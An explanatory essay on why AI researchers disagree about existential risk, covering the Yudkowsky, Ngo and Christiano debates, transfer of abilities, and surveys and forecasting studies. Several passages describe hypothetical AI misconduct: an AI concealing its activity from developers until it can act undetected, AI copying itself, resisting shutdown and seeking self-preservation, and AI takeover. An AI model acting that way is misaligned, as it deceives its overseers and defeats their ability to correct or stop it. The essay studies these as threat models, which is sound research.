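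According to the page, someone can also hold one of these beliefs without the other. Suppose the engineering AI learns new subjects no better than a human engineer does. If a company runs 10,000 copies at ten times human speed, it has the equivalent of 100,000 engineers, who can share what they learn far faster than people can talk. If those copies pursued a harmful goal, they could be very dangerous even without being unusually general. Someone could also expect skills to transfer broadly and still not be very worried.

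### Could an AI do good science without being good at scheming?

In September 2021, Yudkowsky argued in writing with two other AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano, over several days. All three took the dangers of AI seriously, so their conversations are a good test of whether beliefs about generality explain how worried someone is.

Ngo thought people might build an AI that understood the world much better than humans do but was much worse at pursuing goals. He contrasted a mathematician with a chief executive, who needs a long memory, motivation and the ability to stick to a plan for years. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few days might be excellent at them but lose track of what it was doing after a week. If so, people could use it to help make stronger AI safe before any AI became dangerous.

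Yudkowsky replied with the comparison between red and blue cars, and argued that ignorance makes people underestimate what abilities have in common. Ngo answered that ignorance can also make people overestimate it, because we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking creature must both see and hear. This is quite a large concession, because it weakens the argument that we should expect abilities to have more in common when we know little about them.

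He also conceded that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising a huge number of patterns and searching deeply. He expected science to be different because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments, which means working out what each action would cause. A system that can plan an experiment might need little change to plan something else.

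Ngo thought this was a matter of degree, since someone analysing data from a particle collider needs to know much less about influencing the world than a chief executive does. Yudkowsky thought the machinery the work required mattered more than how much the system used it. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century wouldn't have been much easier than making a hundred million.

Yudkowsky and Ngo also disagreed about something that had little to do with generality. Yudkowsky believed that within about three months to two years of the first artificial general intelligence, too many groups would be able to build one that destroyed the world. He thought somebody would have to use AI to prevent this, and he couldn't think of a way to do it with a system that only proved theorems. Ngo was less sure, and expected people to use early systems to create wealth and make scientific advances.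 Even if Yudkowsky had agreed that science and scheming were easy to separate, he would still have had this reason to worry.

AI's recent solutions to open mathematical problems don't tell us much about who was right, because both men had allowed for something like them. Agents that work for days at a time don't clearly count against Ngo either. Developers trained them to do this, so we can't tell whether the skill would have come with scientific ability alone.

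### One decisive insight or many small ones?

Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (1.19⁴ ≈ 2), which would be easy to notice. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to look fairly normal until an AI took over.

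They read the comparison with chimpanzees differently. Christiano pointed out that evolution wasn't optimizing animals to build useful technology, whereas AI developers are trying hard to make useful systems. If generality is useful, developers will build it in as early as they can, while their systems are still weak in other ways. He even thought people could already have made an AI that would keep learning without limit, though far too slowly to be worth building. So he accepted that machines could be general learners but rejected the idea that AI progress was waiting for one missing piece.

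Yudkowsky replied that having most of the pieces can be worth very little. He asked where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they don't build spaceships.

Another of his arguments doesn't depend on generality. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its developers would have a reason to wait, because they would probably catch it, but once it could hide everything, it would have a reason to act. Its behaviour would then change suddenly, even if its ability to hide had improved smoothly.

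Much of the rest was about economics, on which two people could disagree even if they had the same theory of the mind. Christiano thought that when an invention is worth a fortune, many people look for it, so nobody gets very far ahead. Yudkowsky thought people often overlook valuable ideas, and gave the Wright brothers as an example. Christiano answered that their aeroplane was worth little at first, which is why few people were competing with them, and that aeroplanes became important only after an industry had improved them.

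Christiano's predictions have held up rather well so far. He expected coding assistants to go from nearly useless to slightly better, and then to speed up programming a great deal. He also expected AI to take over AI research gradually. The speed-up METR found at Anthropic fits this, and even Claude Mythos Preview's leap in computer security was only months ahead of the trend.

This counts less against Yudkowsky because he made few predictions about the same period. In 2021 he said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's coding model stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two. Christiano deserves credit for making the more specific forecast, but we still don't know whether progress will stay gradual as AI surpasses people in more fields.

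### Who expects transfer, and who is worried?

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects rough estimates from well-known researchers, ranging from 0% for Yann LeCun to about 50% for Christiano and almost 100% for Yudkowsky.

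| | More worried | Less worried |
|---|---|---|
| **More credit to general intelligence** | **Yudkowsky** thinks training an AI to drive red cars also makes it able to drive blue ones. He puts the risk at almost 100%. | **Ngo** took GPT-3 as evidence for Yudkowsky's view of generality over Hanson's. He was more optimistic than Yudkowsky because he expected AI to do most of the safety work at some point. |
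| **Less credit to general intelligence** | **Christiano** rejected the idea of a "core of generality" whose discovery would set off a sudden change. He puts the risk at about 50%. | **LeCun** argues that human intelligence is highly specialised. He puts the risk at 0%. |

The table leaves out a lot. Ngo belongs in the less worried column only by comparison with Yudkowsky, since he described himself as fairly uncertain how hard the problem would be. Christiano accepts more of the idea of general learning than LeCun does. If the table sorted people by whether they expect AI to become broadly capable, rather than whether they expect this to happen suddenly, Christiano would move up a row.

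Having someone in every cell shows that neither belief requires the other, but it doesn't refute the Arbital page's claim, which was only about a tendency. Suppose we sorted 100 researchers and found 40 in Yudkowsky's cell, 40 in LeCun's and 10 in each of the others. We could then guess how worried someone was from their view of general intelligence and be right 80% of the time, despite the 20 exceptions. We can't tell from four famous people whether the real numbers look like that.

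We also can't infer people's reasons from their place in the table. LeCun fits the pattern, but in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast he gave different reasons for thinking the risks were manageable. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) sets out some of them. He expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Both could be true even if an AI picked up a great deal of psychology from learning engineering.

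They compare him with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Yampolskiy argues that keeping a superintelligent AI safe forever would be like keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century. That argument doesn't depend much on transfer either.

### What happens when sceptics and worriers talk for eight weeks?

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried more directly to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023 they brought together 11 people sceptical of the risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. The concerned participants were all experts in the field. Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had recommended them.

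The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read, made forecasts, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or near-permanent collapse by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
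| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Eight weeks of argument changed participants' estimates very little. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments: politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

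The two groups were almost equally sure that AI would become broadly capable this century, yet their final estimates of the risk differed more than 160-fold. So the difference can't come mainly from whether they expected broad AI. But someone could expect broad AI without believing that one ability transfers to others, because developers could reach 95% of fields by working through them one at a time.

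Rosenberg and colleagues name four important sources of disagreement. The groups differed on how long AI would take to far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Transfer isn't on the list, but it could partly explain the disagreement about timing, since an AI whose abilities help each other should need less time to surpass people in every field. The other three disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about transfer.

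Of the questions considered, the one that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would report by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Questions about progress in many other AI capabilities seemed to matter even less. This is some evidence against the idea that the groups mostly disagreed about capabilities, though a question specifically about transfer might have narrowed the gap more.

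Beliefs about generality and worry may also go together because researchers influence their peers. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. That could be because people trust their peers' judgement, or because their peers may have seen new evidence. Either way, someone who joins a circle of researchers influenced by Yudkowsky may pick up both his view of intelligence and his level of worry, even if neither belief led them to the other.

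Concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the study, suggested that this difference might come from the positions themselves rather than from taste. Anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before. Consistent with this, pessimistic conclusions in the podcast interviews that Koçak and colleagues analysed rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 compared with 5.47.

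### Do larger studies find transfer among the causes?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he contacted. He found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others exaggerate the risks. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent and tend to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

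The clusters are mostly about goals and control, but Field couldn't have found one based on transfer, because none of his nine statements mentioned it. He defined artificial general intelligence as AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists, "in addition to potentially having other advanced capabilities." This definition leaves open whether such an AI would have those other capabilities, which is the question in dispute about transfer.

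One survey statement, that existing approaches to machine learning could produce this kind of AI, comes fairly close to the belief. Only 27% of respondents agreed with it, but safety researchers agreed more on average (3.57 on a scale from 1 to 5) than academics (2.40) or people in industry (2.29). Safety researchers were also much less likely to say that people overstate the risks. We would expect this pattern if believing in powerful AI makes people worry, but the safety researchers' averages probably come from just seven people, since each is a multiple of one seventh.

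Field puts more emphasis on familiarity with safety research. One idea in that research is that AIs with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew more about this idea, called instrumental convergence, were less likely to think the risks were overstated. The correlation was −0.23, which when squared means that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The worry could also come first and lead people to read about safety. When Field gave participants short passages to read, their views hardly changed.

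Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments from Lex Fridman's interviews, including 209 conclusions about existential risk, and had two people check a sample. They paired optimistic conclusions with other speakers' pessimistic ones, and the two contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. Speakers mostly disagreed about what would happen and what would cause it, and rarely about what AI could do at present.

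The result could reflect disagreement about transfer, but it could also reflect disagreement about how quickly companies will copy a breakthrough, or whether people can recover from a failure. Knowing that people disagree about causes isn't enough to identify which causes they have in mind. The reasons the speakers gave in public may also differ from the ones that convinced them.

*Why They Disagree* counts against the common explanation that optimists and pessimists care about different things. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable. If the main disagreements are about what will happen, evidence about whether an AI's strength in one ability carries over to others could in principle change some researchers' minds.

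People who build AI also disagree about the other half of the Arbital page's claim, which concerns returns. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about whether AI would improve itself faster and faster. Testing the whole claim would require asking the same people how much they expect ability in one field to help in another, how fast they expect AI to improve itself, and how worried they are.

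### Why do both sides claim language models as support?

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that GPT-3 had a simpler design and did a wider range of things than even he had argued for in his debate with Hanson. He counted this as his mistake, but one that moved him further from Hanson's view. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but argued that because it could do a fair amount of reasoning without pursuing goals, intelligence and goal-seeking might be easier to separate than Yudkowsky thought. Christiano thought language models had simply become better and more useful as they grew.

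Each researcher had noticed something true about the models. They had broad abilities and a simple design, weren't very good at pursuing goals, and improved fairly steadily with size. Someone who thinks skills are separate can still attribute the breadth to the training text. A single result can support all of these views because they differ mostly in what they predict will happen next.

Some of this support has weakened. Ngo's point was stronger when language models could only write text, before developers turned them into agents. Yudkowsky suspected in 2021 that making such models larger would not be enough to produce "GPT-6 which is a true AGI." OpenAI's president has since suggested that the real GPT-6 might fit that description. But leading developers now add a lot of reinforcement learning to pretraining, so GPT-6 doesn't show whether size alone would have been enough.

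Some researchers have changed their minds a little. Ngo once found the comparison between humans and chimpanzees fairly convincing, but moved away from it because of the role culture played in the human leap, much the same reason Pope later gave. Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He also slightly widened his estimate of the gap between an ordinary person and a genius, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to far beyond it. Neither change brought him and Christiano much closer to agreement.

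Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept saying events had proved him right when he hadn't predicted them, and pressed him for a bet. They spent much of the evening looking for one. Yudkowsky said his most confident beliefs were about what would happen after AI had far surpassed people, so a bet on those beliefs would be settled too late to be useful.

Ngo had more success getting a prediction from Yudkowsky by asking how good AI could become at scientific research without general intelligence. Ngo expected such an AI to overtake a below-average person, and thought it would be odd for it to get stuck in the fairly narrow gap between that person and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected it would get stuck before reaching the below-average person.

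AI has since produced mathematics that no human had managed, so it did not get stuck there, at least in mathematics. Yudkowsky could say that the systems must have become general, or that mathematics was always the exception. Ngo could say that the systems got this far by getting better at mathematics in particular. To settle this, the two researchers would have needed to agree in 2021 on how to recognise a general system, but neither proposed a test.
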